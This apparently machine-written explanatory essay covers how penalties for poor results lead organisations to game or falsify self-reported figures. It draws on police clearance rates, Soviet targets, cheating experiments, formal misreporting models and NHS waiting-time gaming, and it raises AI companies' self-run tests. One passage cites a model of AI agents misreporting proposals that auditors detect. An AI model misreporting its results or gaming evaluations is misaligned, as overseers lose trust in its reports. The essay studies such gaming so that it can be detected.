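# How reliable are evaluation results when a poor result is punished?

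## What a penalty does to a measurement

Some jurisdictions in the United States have judged their police departments by the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that the police solve. Administrators and the public put pressure on departments with low rates. Officers found it easy to raise the rate by leaving citizens' complaints unrecorded or by recording them only after solving the crime. Outsiders could hardly check, because nobody else kept a list of complaints. The social psychologist Donald Campbell describes the case in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), drawing on research by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick.

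When an organisation is punished for a poor result and helps produce the figure, an improvement in the figure may mean that the work has improved, that someone has distorted the measurement, or both. This problem can arise with test scores in schools, waiting times in hospitals and output in factories. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models now face legal consequences connected with tests that they largely run themselves. Economists, psychologists and scholars of public administration have written about the problem since at least the 1950s, when much of the material came from Soviet industry.

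### Basic terms

*True performance* is what an ideal measurement would find if nobody's interest in the result had influenced it. For the police, it is the share of all complaints they actually solve. The *reported result* is the figure that reaches the regulator or the public. Hood and Piotrowska make a similar distinction in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*. They argue that the true and reported values will probably coincide when nobody has a reason to misreport, but that the reported value is likely to shift once a high or low figure brings a reward.

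An *outcome penalty* is a sanction for a poor result, such as a fine, a dismissal or a denial of permission to sell. A *false-report penalty* is a sanction for an untrue or misleading report, whether the underlying result is good or bad. A police chief who expects to be fired over a low clearance rate has a reason to discard complaints, but also has a reason to keep them if a doctored crime log is likely to lead to prosecution. Which reason is stronger depends on the size of each penalty and the chance that the doctoring is discovered.

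Many penalties take effect at a *threshold*, the value at which the consequence of a result changes. Bevan and Hood (2006) point out in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that a threshold pushes those who fall short of it to improve, but also gives those well past it a reason to slip back towards it.

*Gaming* means raising the reported result by means that do not serve the purpose of the measurement. *Falsification* is gaming by recording something untrue. Hood and Piotrowska retell a Soviet cartoon of the 1950s in which a nail factory met its annual target, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail. This was gaming without falsification, because the nail existed and weighed what the managers said it weighed. Hood and Piotrowska use "gaming" more narrowly, for conduct short of outright lying. Leaving complaints out of a crime log is a borderline case, since every entry may be true even though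 the log is incomplete.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Campbell used the police case as evidence for a general claim, now known as Campbell's law. He argued that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

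The clearance rate shows both effects. Missing complaints make the rate inaccurate, and Skolnick also found damage to criminal justice itself. Each confession cleared a case, so a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to earlier unsolved burglaries, and the more he confessed to, the lighter the sentence. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false.

Campbell's second example was a school experiment in Texarkana, in which private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind and were paid according to each child's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test. Campbell thought such tests may well be good indicators of achievement when teachers teach for general competence, but lose that value once the score becomes the goal.

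Campbell took this evidence seriously but called it predominantly anecdotal. The closest thing to a comparison in his paper is from Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the elections, even though elaborate precautions protected the elections and very few protected the census. Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided jobs, money and power, while until recently the census figures had decided very little. One city and one scholar's judgement do not prove a law, but they are a reason not to treat safeguards as proof that a number is sound, because heavy safeguards often mean that somebody has a strong motive to get round them.

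The British economist Charles Goodhart reached a similar idea from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked nominal incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was especially bad for the measure the central bank had chosen. Goodhart's law, which he stated at a conference in Sydney that year, is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart (2018) describes the remark as a throwaway joke based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

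Others took Goodhart's law more seriously than Goodhart did. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated it without the statistics, saying that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Manheim and Garrabrant write in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that wide use has perhaps made the term ambiguous, and that Campbell arguably has a better claim to having had the idea first. Campbell had presented a version of his 1976 paper in Hungary in May 1974, a year before the Sydney conference.

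Goodhart's law describes the breakdown of a statistical relationship, as when the money supply stopped being a usable guide to inflation. Campbell's law adds that the activity being measured gets worse. An official who discards or corrects a broken indicator has dealt with Goodhart's problem but not Campbell's. The burglar still has a light sentence, and the Texarkana pupils have still spent their lessons on the answers to one test.

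Goodhart adds that the people who set targets also want to show success, so they may hesitate to act when they notice manipulation. A regulator is therefore not always neutral when it interprets the figures it receives.

### Four situations behind one good figure

Suppose the regulator learns only that an organisation has met its target. Bevan and Hood, who were studying the English health service, list four situations that could lie behind such a report. In police terms they look like this:

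1. All is well. The police solve more crimes and do the rest of their work as well as before.
2. Unmeasured work has suffered. The police solve more crimes because commanders have pulled officers off patrol, which does not count towards the rate.
3. The police have met the target but not its purpose. Burglars already in custody admit to old burglaries in return for shorter sentences, so the rate goes up without a single extra arrest.
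4. The police have missed the target and concealed it. Officers never wrote down the complaints they could not solve.

Bevan and Hood trace the difficulty of interpreting a good figure to the regulator's ignorance about the people who report it. Some managers disclose their own failures unasked. Others try honestly and neither advertise a failure nor disguise it. A third group shares the regulator's goals but games the target when there is reason and opportunity, and a few managers reject the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. All four groups can report the same clearance rate. A regulator who knew the proportions would know roughly how far to trust a good figure. But the target itself can change the proportions, because honest managers may start to game it once they learn that they are punished for reporting failures.

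Only concealment may require a false statement, and Bevan and Hood note that even concealment can rely on a convenient reading of an ambiguous definition. A penalty for false reports can therefore do only so much. However severe it is, it gives a commander no reason to put officers back on patrol, and an inspector who compared the crime log with the case files would find no discrepancies.

### Distortion and random error

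Every measurement is also wrong by chance. A police department may have a lucky year, and a class may sit its test on a hot afternoon. Campbell credited experimental psychology with a distinction between "variable error", which differs from one measurement to the next, and "constant error", or bias, which pushes in one direction. Gaming produces bias. In symbols,

reported result = true performance + distortion + random error.

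Averaging many observations tends to cancel random errors. The typical error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to a tenth. Averaging does not remove the distortion caused by gaming, because everyone who games the figure pushes it the same way.

Suppose citizens report 1,000 crimes to a police department, which solves 300 of them, a true rate of 30%. If officers leave 250 of the unsolved crimes out of the log, the reported rate is 300 out of 750, or 40%. Suppose an analyst then treats the log as a fair sample and calculates the usual 95% margin of error. For a smaller department with the same habits and only 75 recorded crimes, the margin is about 11 percentage points either way, so the range of 29% to 51% still just includes the true rate. With 750 recorded crimes the range narrows to roughly 36% to 44%, and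 with 7,500 it narrows to 39% to 41%, so more data makes the analyst more confident in a rate that is ten points too high.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, derive the size of such a bias in a simple model. A statistician uses honest historical data to build a scoring formula, such as one for consumer credit. Future applicants know the formula and can inflate the characteristics it uses, at a cost. Inflating a characteristic with weight *β* by an amount *a* adds *βa* to the applicant's score and costs *ca*²/2, where *c* measures how expensive manipulation is. The applicant does best by choosing *a* = *β*/*c*, which raises the score by *β*²/*c*. This bias does not depend on the number of applicants. Doubling the characteristic's weight quadruples the bias, which is a fair formal counterpart to Campbell's "the more".

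In this model the statistician can correct the scores by subtracting the bias from each one. Applicants still spend resources on manipulation that no longer gains them anything, because anyone who stopped would fall behind. To make the correction, the statistician needs data from before the manipulation began and an estimate of the resources that manipulation takes. A regulator who receives figures from a hospital or a company will seldom have both.

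Hood and Piotrowska observe that when a government attaches a reward or penalty to an existing figure, the values from before and after are no longer comparable, because the reported change mixes any real change with the effect of the new incentive. More reports from the same source cannot separate the two. That requires an audit by someone other than the reporting party, or a second measurement of the same thing by people who are not subject to the penalty or in a setting where it does not apply.

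### Penalties compared with rewards

The Texarkana contractors were trying to earn a payment, while the police were trying to avoid blame. Several psychological arguments suggest that a threatened loss should produce more cheating than a promised gain of equal size. People may weigh losses more heavily than gains (loss aversion). They may take more risks to avoid a loss, and cheating is usually risky. They may also feel entitled to what they already have, or find a lie easier to excuse when it only protects them.

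Grolleau, Kocher and Sutan (2014), in *Cheating and Loss Aversion*, tested the idea on 259 participants in a laboratory in Dijon. Participants had five minutes to work through 20 pairs of number grids and earned €1.50 for each pair in which they found two numbers that added up to 10. One group received its money afterwards. The other received an envelope with the full €30 at the start and had to return whatever it had not earned. A given score earned the same amount in both groups. The experimenter checked some participants' answers, while the rest counted their own, shredded the sheet and reported a number.

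With checking, participants solved about the same number of pairs whether they stood to gain (3.93 on average) or to lose (4.00). Without checking, those who stood to gain reported 5.42 pairs and those who stood to lose reported 9.56. Measured against the checked groups, participants facing a loss exaggerated almost four times as much as those facing a gain. Men accounted for most of the effect. Their average report rose from 5.50 when they stood to gain to 11.94 when they stood to lose, while the smaller rise among women was not statistically significant. The published version of *Cheating and Loss Aversion*, with 600 participants, reached the same conclusion.

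*The effect of gain and loss framing on cheating* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2025) contradicts that finding. It reports seven studies with 3,803 online workers, none of which found a difference in cheating between gains and losses. One study, with 800 people, followed the Dijon design closely. Participants had two minutes to answer 15 logic questions, and either earned 50 cents for each correct answer or lost 50 cents for each wrong one from a larger starting sum. Those whose answers the researchers checked got 1.90 right on average. Those who marked their own work reported an average of 6.05 when they stood to gain and 5.98 when they stood to lose. Across all seven studies, the difference between gains and losses was 0.004 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.061 to 0.069). Raising the stake from 20 cents to $5 had no detectable effect.

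Zeif and Yechiam cite eight earlier reports of more cheating under losses and seven studies that failed to find it. For small sums and online workers, their estimate is better because it rests on far more people and two of the seven studies followed plans registered in advance. It does not fully refute the Dijon result. Participants there held thirty euros in cash and had to give some of it back, whereas the online workers only read about a deduction, and this difference might matter.

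Research on honest effort gives another reason for caution about laboratory results. *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* pooled earlier studies and estimated that wording an incentive as a loss raised output by 0.33 standard deviations in laboratory experiments and 0.02 in field experiments.

All these cheating experiments hold the amount of money constant and vary only how they present it to the participant. Real outcome penalties generally change the stakes too. Few employers offer a bonus as large as the loss of a career, and no participant in Dijon or online risked a job. A null result on wording therefore doesn't show how a hospital manager behaves when threatened with dismissal, or a company when threatened with a sales ban.

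Both experiments found that people who marked their own work reported far more correct answers than people whose work someone else marked, whether they stood to gain or to lose. Most of the self-markers reported well below the maximum. Only about 7% of the Dijon participants who held the cash and marked their own work claimed all 20 pairs, and the others who exaggerated chose numbers that an experimenter might believe.

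## A simple model of when misreporting pays

A firm that reports its own results can compare what it would lose by admitting a poor result with what it would lose by hiding it. From this comparison, a few lines of algebra can predict which firms will misreport, by how much, and what share of the reported passes will be false.

### Penalty, cost and audit

Suppose a regulator asks firms for a safety score and fines every firm that reports a score below a threshold *c*. A firm's true score is *t*, and the fine (the outcome penalty) is *F*. The firm can add *m* points to its true score at a cost of *km*²/2, where *k* measures how hard the score is to inflate. With probability *p*, an auditor catches a firm that inflates its score, and the firm then pays a false-report penalty *L*. Each firm knows all these quantities, reports once, and does whatever costs it least.

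The squared term makes each extra point cost more than the last. If *k* = 2, one point costs 1, five points cost 25 and ten cost 100. This suits cases where a little favourable rounding costs almost nothing, but a large distortion requires forged records and colleagues who keep quiet. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, gives three reasons why misreporting is costly: checks may lead to penalties, falsifying numbers takes time and resources, and people tend to dislike lying. Here *pL* is the expected penalty, and *km*²/2 covers the other two.

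A firm at or above the threshold gains nothing by bending its score. A firm below it can report honestly and pay *F*, or it can raise its score just as far as *c*. It misreports when

*F* > *k*(*c* − *t*)²/2 + *pL*.

Solving for *c* − *t* gives the widest gap that a firm will cover by misreporting:

widest gap = √(2(*F* − *pL*)/*k*).

Suppose true scores are spread evenly from 50 to 100, the threshold is 75, the fine is 100 and *k* = 2. Half of the firms truly pass. Without audits, firms overstate their scores by at most 10 points, so every firm with a true score between 65 and 75 reports 75. These firms make up 20% of the total, so reported passes rise from 50% to 70%, and 20 of every 70 passes, or 29%, are false.

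Adding audits with an expected penalty of 64 (for example, a 16% chance of detection and a penalty of 400) shrinks the widest gap to 6 points.

| Fine *F* | Expected false-report penalty *pL* | Widest gap (points) | Reported passes | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 70% | 29% |
| 100 | 64 | 6 | 62% | 19% |
| 200 | 64 | 11.7 | 73% | 32% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

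Doubling the fine without changing the audits produces a larger share of false passes than the original fine did with no audits. Misreporting stops only when the expected penalty, *pL*, reaches the fine, *F*. Below that level, the gap shrinks slowly at first as the expected penalty rises, because of the square root. With a fine of 100, an expected penalty of 64 offsets 64% of the fine but narrows the gap by only 40%, and halving the gap takes an expected penalty of 75.

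The share of false passes also depends on how many firms fall just short of the threshold. If the true scores were spread evenly from 65 to 85, half of the firms would still truly pass, but without audits every firm would report a pass, so half of the reported passes would be false.

So far, a firm that the auditor catches loses *L* but keeps its pass. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models AI agents that submit proposals to one another for approval, and in that model detection also cancels the gain from misreporting. If a firm that is caught likewise loses its pass, a misreporter expects to lose *p*(*F* + *L*) instead of *pL*. With a penalty of 400, the chance of detection needed to stop all misreporting then falls from 25% to 20%, so the auditor needs fewer checks. At a 16% chance of detection, the widest gap falls from 6 points to 4.5.

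In this model, every misreporting firm reports exactly 75. The reported scores therefore have a gap just below the threshold and a cluster at it, the pattern that bunching tests are designed to detect.

### Real improvement and bent figures

The firms above could only bend their scores. Suppose now that a firm can also raise its true score by *e* points at a cost of *he*²/2, and leave audits out. A firm that is *g* points short needs *e* + *m* = *g*. The cheapest mix is the one where the last point costs the same by either route, so that *he* = *km*. It follows that

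real share of the closed gap = *e*/*g* = *k*/(*h* + *k*).

When a measure is easy to bend, most of the gain is false. If *k* = 2 and *h* = 8, improving is four times as expensive as bending, and the real share is 20%. A firm that starts ten points short then improves by two points and bends its score by eight. If *k* = 18 and *h* = 2, the same firm improves by nine points and bends its score by one.

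The fine does not appear in the formula. With squared costs, a larger fine leads more firms to close the gap, but the share of each closed gap that comes from real improvement stays the same. To change that share, the regulator has to make the figure harder to misreport or make improvement cheaper.

The share of passes that are genuine is different from the share of a firm's gain that is genuine. A firm that combines real improvement with misreporting still has a true score below 75, so its pass is false even if it achieved nine tenths of its gain honestly. Two regulators could therefore both find that 30% of passes are false, even if one's industry has become much safer and the other's has hardly changed.

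### Effort that moves to measured tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a distortion that can arise without anyone reporting a false figure. It occurs when an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests cover.

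In the model, the worker divides effort among tasks and receives a fixed wage plus an amount *α* for each unit of measured performance. The measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk. Suppose tests measure basic skills but cannot measure higher-order thinking. An extra unit of effort is worth *B*₁ to the school if it goes into basic skills and *B*₂ if it goes into higher-order thinking. Let *s* be the effort that a teacher withdraws from higher-order thinking for each extra unit put into basic skills. Leaving noise aside, the best rate of pay is

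*α* = *B*₁ − *sB*₂.

If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and *s* is 0.5, the school should pay half of what basic skills are worth. If *s* is 1, it should pay no bonus, and if the displaced teaching is then worth more than the basic skills, the formula gives a negative bonus. Noise in the measure moves the rate closer to zero, because a risk-averse teacher wants compensation for an uncertain wage. But *s* can be negative, when work on one skill makes the other easier to teach, and this strengthens the case for a bonus.

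In a second example, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in their linear model has no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder does not mind risk. Any bonus would draw all of the builder's attention to speed. The proof assumes that effort moves freely between tasks and that the builder will do some work for a fixed wage and divide it as the homeowner asks.

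An outcome penalty on one measured score has the same effect as a large *α*. One remedy that Holmstrom and Milgrom derive is to assign easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people, and to give strong incentives only to those doing the easily measured ones.

They discuss manipulation of the measure itself in a footnote. If manipulation wastes resources, the employer should weaken the incentive until the waste balances the gain in useful work, and for some costs the best contract is the same as the one for a noisy measure. They also cite a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes answers to the statewide basic-skills tests to improve her own rating.

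### Contracts when falsification is costly

*Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) describes two main ways economists have studied false reports. In models of costly verification, which go back to Robert Townsend's 1979 work on loans, the lender can learn the truth by paying for a check. In models of costly misreporting, the liar loses something by lying even if nobody checks.

Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, studied contracts between two people when one of them can misreport their income at a cost. That person has an uncertain income and dislikes risk, while the other has a fixed income and does not mind risk. For a broad class of falsification costs, the best contract that prevents all falsification sets a payment that does not depend on reported income when it is low. When reported income is higher, the payment rises with it,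 but by less than one for one, which keeps the gain from a small lie below its cost. Lacker and Weinberg also found that the best contract overall may allow some falsification.

A fine at a threshold, by contrast, makes the last tenth of a point before the threshold worth 100 to the firm. Suppose the regulator instead charges 4 for each point below 75, so that a firm reporting 50 still pays 100. Without audits, a firm inflates its score until another point costs as much as it saves, which happens at 2 points when *k* = 2. The share of firms reporting a pass falls from 70% under the fixed fine to 54%, and the share of those passes that are false falls from 29% to 7%.

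With the slope, every firm below 75 distorts its score a little, and the average distortion across all firms hardly changes (0.96 points instead of 1). But no firm gains more than 4 from misreporting, so an expected false-report penalty of 4 is enough to stop it, compared with 100 under the fixed fine. This assumes that an auditor detects a two-point distortion as easily as a ten-point one, which is optimistic.

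Without audits, any slope leads to some bending, because bending a result by a fraction of a point has almost no downside. Keith Crocker and Joel Slemrod reached a similar result in 2007 for executives who can inflate profits. Lauzier (2021) explains in *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts* that the only contract in Crocker and Slemrod's model that prevents all manipulation is completely flat, which gives the executive no reason to work.

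Lauzier shows that whether the best contract allows manipulation depends on how the cost of manipulating rises with its size. In the model, an entrepreneur can borrow secretly and put the money into the business to make its profit look higher. If the interest rate is the same for any loan, the best contract leaves no reason to manipulate, because the financier can pay the entrepreneur what manipulation would have brought in. This preserves the incentive to work and avoids the waste. In the firms' case, if each false point cost a constant 5, a charge of 4 per point would lead to no misreporting. When the interest rate rises with the size of the loan, replacing manipulation with a payment changes the incentive to work, and the best contract sometimes allows manipulation because doing so gets more effort out of the entrepreneur. A regulator who wants no misreporting may therefore have to give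 up some of the pressure to improve.

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) comes closest to the pass/fail model above. A regulator approves or rejects a product, such as a car whose maker can install a device that lowers emissions only during the test. Falsifying costs more the further the reported value is from the true one. The paper's best test sets the passing threshold above the standard the regulator cares about. In the firms' case, a regulator who wants true scores of at least 75 would set the threshold at 85. Without audits, a firm can inflate its score by up to 10 points, so firms at 75 or above reach 85 and firms below 75 don't try. Half of the firms pass, all with true scores of at least 75, although 20% of all firms have falsified their scores.

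This trick makes sound firms pay for falsification. It also requires the regulator to know how much falsification costs and to have room to set the passing standard above the real one. When falsifying is cheap, Perez-Richet and Skreta find that even the highest possible standard does not separate good products from bad. Their proof assumes that large lies cost less per point than small ones. The squared cost used here assumes the reverse, but the example with the firms still works.

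### Why higher stakes can make a result less informative

If every firm has the same *k* and faces a sloped charge, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, the regulator can subtract the same two points from nearly every failing report. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, instead consider people who differ in how easily they can game. Each person has a natural action, which is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and a gaming ability, which determines how hard it is for them to go beyond that action. As the stakes rise, an observer learns more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

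The pass/fail model shows why. If half of the firms have *k* = 2 and the other half *k* = 8, with a fine of 100 and no audits, the widest gaps are 10 and 5 points. Between true scores of 65 and 70, only the firms that are good at misreporting pass, so a firm at 66 can pass while a safer firm at 69 fails. If the fine rises to 400, the gaps become 20 and 10 points, and the range in which the result depends only on skill at misreporting doubles in width, running from 55 to 65.

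In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik work out how much weight a decision-maker should put on a figure that people can game. For instance, a bank sets a borrower's credit using a score, to which it gives weight *β*. If the effort of gaming grows with the square of the increase in the score, the borrower raises the score by *β* times their gaming ability. In the simplest case, where natural scores (those without gaming) and gaming abilities vary equally and independently, the reported score explains a share 1/(1 + *β*²) of the variation in natural scores. The share is 100% when the score has no consequences, 68% at a weight of 0.68 and 50% at a weight of 1.

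A bank that estimated the weight from old data, from when borrowers reported honestly, would choose 1. A bank that kept re-estimating as borrowers adapted would settle at about 0.68, where the weight it uses matches the weight it estimates from the resulting data. The most accurate decisions come from a weight of about 0.59. At that weight borrowers game less, and the data improve enough that a new estimate would be 0.74. Raising the weight in response would make decisions less accurate, so the bank must be able to commit in advance to keeping it at 0.59.

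These results assume that gaming ability differs between people, that gaming produces nothing of value, and that the decision-maker cares about the natural action. Frankel and Kartik point out that the advice can reverse if gaming ability is worth knowing.

Evidence from Brazil suggests that this last condition matters. Many final-year pupils took the ENEM, a national exam originally used to measure school quality. From 2009, selective federal universities began using it for admissions, at different times in different states. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, used this staggered change to compare similar pupils who took the exam under low or high stakes. Under high stakes, the gap in average scores between private and public schools widened by about 10%, and the increase was especially large at private schools that focused on exam preparation. Yet the correlation between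 scores and success at university, measured by whether students stayed and graduated, rose by roughly 10% to 30%. It also rose among students on the same courses, so better university places do not explain the rise.

Private-school pupils had improved across a wide range of skills, and they tended to improve most in those that best predicted success at university. In the model's terms, the exam was hard to game and much of the preparation was real learning. The study therefore contradicts a general claim that higher stakes make results less informative, but the mechanism that Frankel and Kartik describe can still apply to measures where gaming adds nothing useful. The study also concerns pupils competing for places, whereas Reyes and colleagues note a large literature in which teachers and schools respond to high-stakes tests by drilling narrowly, selecting who sits the test, and cheating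 outright.

### Where the model fails

The model assumes that every firm misreports whenever it pays, but some people will not. If half of the firms just below the threshold always told the truth, the reported pass rate without audits would be 60% instead of 70%, and 17% of the reported passes would be false instead of 29%. One example of such honesty in Bevan and Hood is St George's, a London hospital trust that in 2000 twice drew attention to failures in its own heart and lung transplant programme and stopped the operations itself.

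In the model, honest managers have most reason to start gaming when their score is just below the pass mark. Without audits, an honest firm with a true score of 74 pays a fine of 100 that it could have avoided by inflating its score at a cost of 1. Bevan and Hood liken the shift from honesty to gaming to bad money driving out good. If more managers make that shift over time, an estimate of false passes from the first year of a penalty may be too low for the fifth.

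Uncertainty about the threshold discourages some low-scoring firms from misreporting but leads some higher-scoring firms to start. Suppose firms think the threshold is equally likely to be 75 or 80, with a fine of 100, *k* = 2 and no audits. A firm at 66 would have spent 81 to reach a known threshold of 75, but it now reports honestly because the same 81 would give it only an even chance of passing. A firm at 76, which would have reported honestly, now reports 80. The share of firms that misreport rises from 20% to 24%, while the largest distortion falls from 10 points to about 7.5.

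Repeated reporting also changes the calculation, because some distortions borrow from future results, as when a company books next year's sales early. A firm whose true score is 71 every year, and which plans only one year ahead, borrows 4 points to reach 75. The next year it starts from 67 and borrows 8. In the third year it starts from 63, and borrowing 12 points would cost 144, more than the fine. It therefore reports 63, which is 8 points below its true score, and a regulator who saw only the reports would conclude that safety had suddenly become much worse.

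Firms above the threshold can also have reason to distort their results if this year's result affects next year's target. Soviet planners set targets that way, and Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's remark that a wise director would fulfil the plan by 105% but never by 125%. Managers who expected to stay in their jobs held output down to avoid a harder target, so figures just above the plan could understate a factory's capacity.

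## How figures are distorted, as seen in English hospitals and ambulances

In 2001 the British government began to manage the National Health Service (NHS) in England with targets and threats, an approach Bevan and Hood compare to Soviet planning. Each year it published a "star rating", from zero to three stars, for every NHS trust, which runs a group of hospitals or an ambulance service. A few "key targets" mattered most, and six of the nine for general hospitals concerned waiting times. Trusts with three stars won public praise and more freedom from central control, while managers of trusts with no stars risked dismissal. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009) report in *Naming and shaming* that twelve trusts received no stars in 2001 and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

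The ratings lasted until 2005 and applied only in England. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had recently gained control of their own health services and attached no such penalties to waiting times. In Wales there was even a belief that hospitals would get extra money if they failed their targets. Researchers can therefore compare England with the other three countries, whereas they rarely have a comparison group when a government introduces a penalty everywhere at once.

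### The reported gains

Reported waiting times in England fell quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients in emergency departments stayed longer than four hours. Between April and June 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were using the departments. Since 1996, ambulance services had had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. This became a key target in the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

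The government lowered the longest permitted wait for planned operations in steps, from 18 months in March 2001 to 6 months in December 2005. In March 2003, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months for admission. The figure was 10% of patients on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Much of this data came from the trusts that the government was rating, and Bevan and Hood found that nobody had audited it systematically. Between a patient's call for help and the published percentage, people can distort the figure when they decide which cases count, how to classify them, when the clock starts, when to measure, where to direct effort, what to write down and what to publish.

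### Which cases count

The target for planned operations covered only patients on an "active" list. Hospitals could suspend patients from this list if they were temporarily unfit or unavailable, and remove them if they had died or received treatment elsewhere. When a suspended patient returned to the list, the time spent suspended did not count towards the target.

These rules are reasonable, since a hospital isn't to blame when a patient is on holiday. But the hospital's own managers and doctors decided whom to suspend, so a manager could keep a patient from exceeding the limit by suspending them instead of arranging the operation. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, found that hospitals suspended and removed more patients when more patients on their lists were about to exceed the limit.

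Providers can also control which cases count by preventing them from arising. Family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair, who seemed not to know, that many practices had responded by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. A patient who cannot book an appointment is not recorded as having a long wait.

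Published death rates can also tempt surgeons to choose lower-risk patients. About 2% of patients die in the operations that Bevan and Hood discuss, so a surgeon who operates on 100 people a year expects two deaths, and a third death raises the rate from 2% to 3%. Bevan and Hood cite anecdotal evidence that surgeons became reluctant to take high-risk patients, who stand to gain most from surgery.

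### How staff classify cases

The eight-minute target applied to "category A" calls, meaning immediately life-threatening emergencies. The share of emergency calls that ambulance services put in this category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Patients' conditions are unlikely to have differed enough between services to explain this range. A service that puts few calls in the category has fewer to rush to, and one that adds easy calls close to its depots raises the percentage it reaches within eight minutes.

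In some places, the classification also made patients in urgent need wait behind less serious cases in category A.

Another target required hospitals to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours of the decision to admit them. Some hospitals met the target by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds, leaving patients on the same trolleys.

### When the clock starts and stops

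Ambulance services started counting the eight minutes at different points. A service that starts its clock when a crew sets off will report a shorter time for the same call than one that starts it when the telephone rings.

The four-hour limit in emergency departments started when the patient entered the department, so some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them in time. This did not shorten the patient's real wait, and it kept the ambulance from answering another call. The hospital trust protected its own figure but worsened the ambulance trust's response times, and may have harmed a seriously ill person elsewhere.

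A doctor who had not yet reached a diagnosis could also meet the four-hour target by admitting the patient to a ward, because the measured wait ended when the hospital discharged, transferred or admitted the patient.

### When measurement happens

Surveys by the British Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, found that many hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations during the period in which the government measured emergency waits. Patients who came in that period did wait less, and every entry in the records could be true, but the figure was still a poor guide to waits during the rest of the year. Similarly, some car software recognises an emissions test and cleans up the exhaust only until the test ends.

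In the first year of the star ratings, the 18-month limit for planned operations applied only on one day at the end of March. A hospital could therefore let waits grow for most of the year and clear the backlog before that day. From 2002–03 the government also counted patients over a limit at the end of every other month, which made this harder.

### Where effort goes

A major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Over two years, incident forms recorded 25 patients who lost their vision as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number is probably higher. New patients did get their appointments sooner, so an auditor who checked the waiting times would have found them correct.

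Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this shift of effort towards measured tasks. The shift also limited what patients could learn about the quality of care from the star ratings. A study of adult critical care found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of its treatment. Patients could find a dangerously poor service in a three-star trust or an excellent one in a trust with no stars.

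### What staff write down

Ambulance response times normally thin out gradually, so that a few more calls take seven minutes than eight, and a few more take eight than nine. At some services the records instead had a spike at eight minutes and few calls just after it. Inspectors concluded that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. (The methods for analysing such a spike belong to the next section.)

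Hospital waiting lists had similar problems. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported that nine trusts had adjusted their lists inappropriately, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Three had done so for about three years or longer. Some adjustments came from junior staff following an incorrect procedure, while others looked deliberate. At five of the trusts, the adjustments became known only after pressure from outsiders.

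The Audit Commission, which audited local NHS spending, then made spot checks at 41 trusts between June and November 2002. It found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 trusts and evidence of deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three (about 7%). The true number of trusts that falsified figures may be higher, because a spot check can miss falsification that leaves the records consistent.

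Omitted records are harder to detect than altered ones. Micheli (2014), in *How Measures Drive Behaviours*, describes a police inspectorate report that found police in England and Wales failed to record about one in five crimes reported to them, more than 800,000 a year. Inspectors heard that managers' targets for reducing crime had led officers to record fewer crimes.

### What the authorities publish

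Figures can also be distorted after staff have recorded them honestly. The Scottish health service gave a special code to patients who had postponed their treatment or whose cases it considered low priority or highly specialised, and left them out of its published waiting lists. In December 2002 nearly 109,000 people were waiting in Scotland, but the published figure was under 79,000, according to *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007).

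Scotland's published figures showed almost nobody waiting more than 12 months, which met its own guarantee. With the coded patients included, the share was about one in ten, so the 10% that Bevan and Hood give for Scotland in March 2003 probably includes them. Scottish managers faced no threat of dismissal over waiting times, so figures can be made to look better than they are even without a harsh penalty. Having to defend the figures in public may give ministers enough reason to want them to look good.

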